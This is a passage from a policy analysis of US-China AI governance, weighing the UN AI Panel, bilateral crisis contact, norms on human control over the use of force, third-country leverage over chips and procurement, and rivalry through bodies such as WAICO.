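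The Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents appeared in the same month that Washington proposed the channel, but the timing is weak evidence that the brief prompted the proposal. The agents were American and both companies had disclosed what happened, so US officials had little need for a UN panel to inform them.

Environmental agreements suggest that scientific assessments matter most when they inform a treaty with binding limits, and the AI Panel has no such treaty to inform. The UN's climate panel has reported since 1990, and global emissions have continued to rise. Assessments of the ozone layer had more effect because governments used them to tighten the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which already had binding limits and restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

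#### Regular contact

Officials who know one another may be quicker to contact each other in a crisis. The clearest evidence of this would be a warning that one government sent and the other acted on, or meetings that continued through a serious dispute.

So far the bilateral talks have offered more of this contact than the UN has. The United States skipped the launch of the Dialogue in 2025 and sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, said that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The UN meetings could become more useful if the bilateral talks broke down, because both countries could still send people to them.

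#### Norms

A norm restrains a government when the government forgoes a useful action because others would consider it unacceptable. Repeating a phrase in speeches is much weaker evidence of restraint, since a government can do that without giving anything up.

Human control over the use of force is probably the best candidate for such a norm in AI. Xi has discussed it with two American presidents who disagree about most AI policy, and the promise has become broader. However, the United States voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command in December 2025. If a norm is developing, it comes more from direct talks about weapons than from the UN's work on civilian AI. Outsiders also cannot see whether either military follows it.

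#### Pressure from other countries

Countries outside the rivalry have more influence than their share of computing power suggests. Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to making advanced chips, other countries host the data centres that Chinese companies rent, and many more buy the finished services. A large group of governments could refuse to buy models that had not passed independent tests. If a developer or a major power then changed its practice, that would be strong evidence of outside pressure. The 22 countries that called for mandatory testing in September have taken a step towards this, but their declaration does not yet restrict what governments buy.

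Their motives are mixed, however. Rivalry brings developing countries cheaper models, training and attention from ministers, so a government with offers from both powers has little reason to ask them to slow down. But the rivalry also puts pressure on third countries. The American chip rule affects their data centres, which may have to choose between advanced chips and their Chinese customers. On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian firms to its export-control blacklist.

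### A new field of competition

The framework also gives the rivals more to compete over. They can seek votes for their resolutions, places for their experts and members for their own organisations, and they can even argue about whether to call the technology AI. WAICO and the American-led G20 principles have already extended this contest beyond the UN.

Some of this competition is harmless or even useful. If China and the United States compete to train African engineers, the engineers benefit, and neither power has to release an unsafe model to take part. The danger is that either power could start making its help conditional on excluding the other. A chip licence that depended on leaving WAICO, or a training programme that required a ministry to use only Chinese models, would make development policy part of the race. The UN's texts on civilian AI would not prevent such conditions, because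 they impose no duties on either power.
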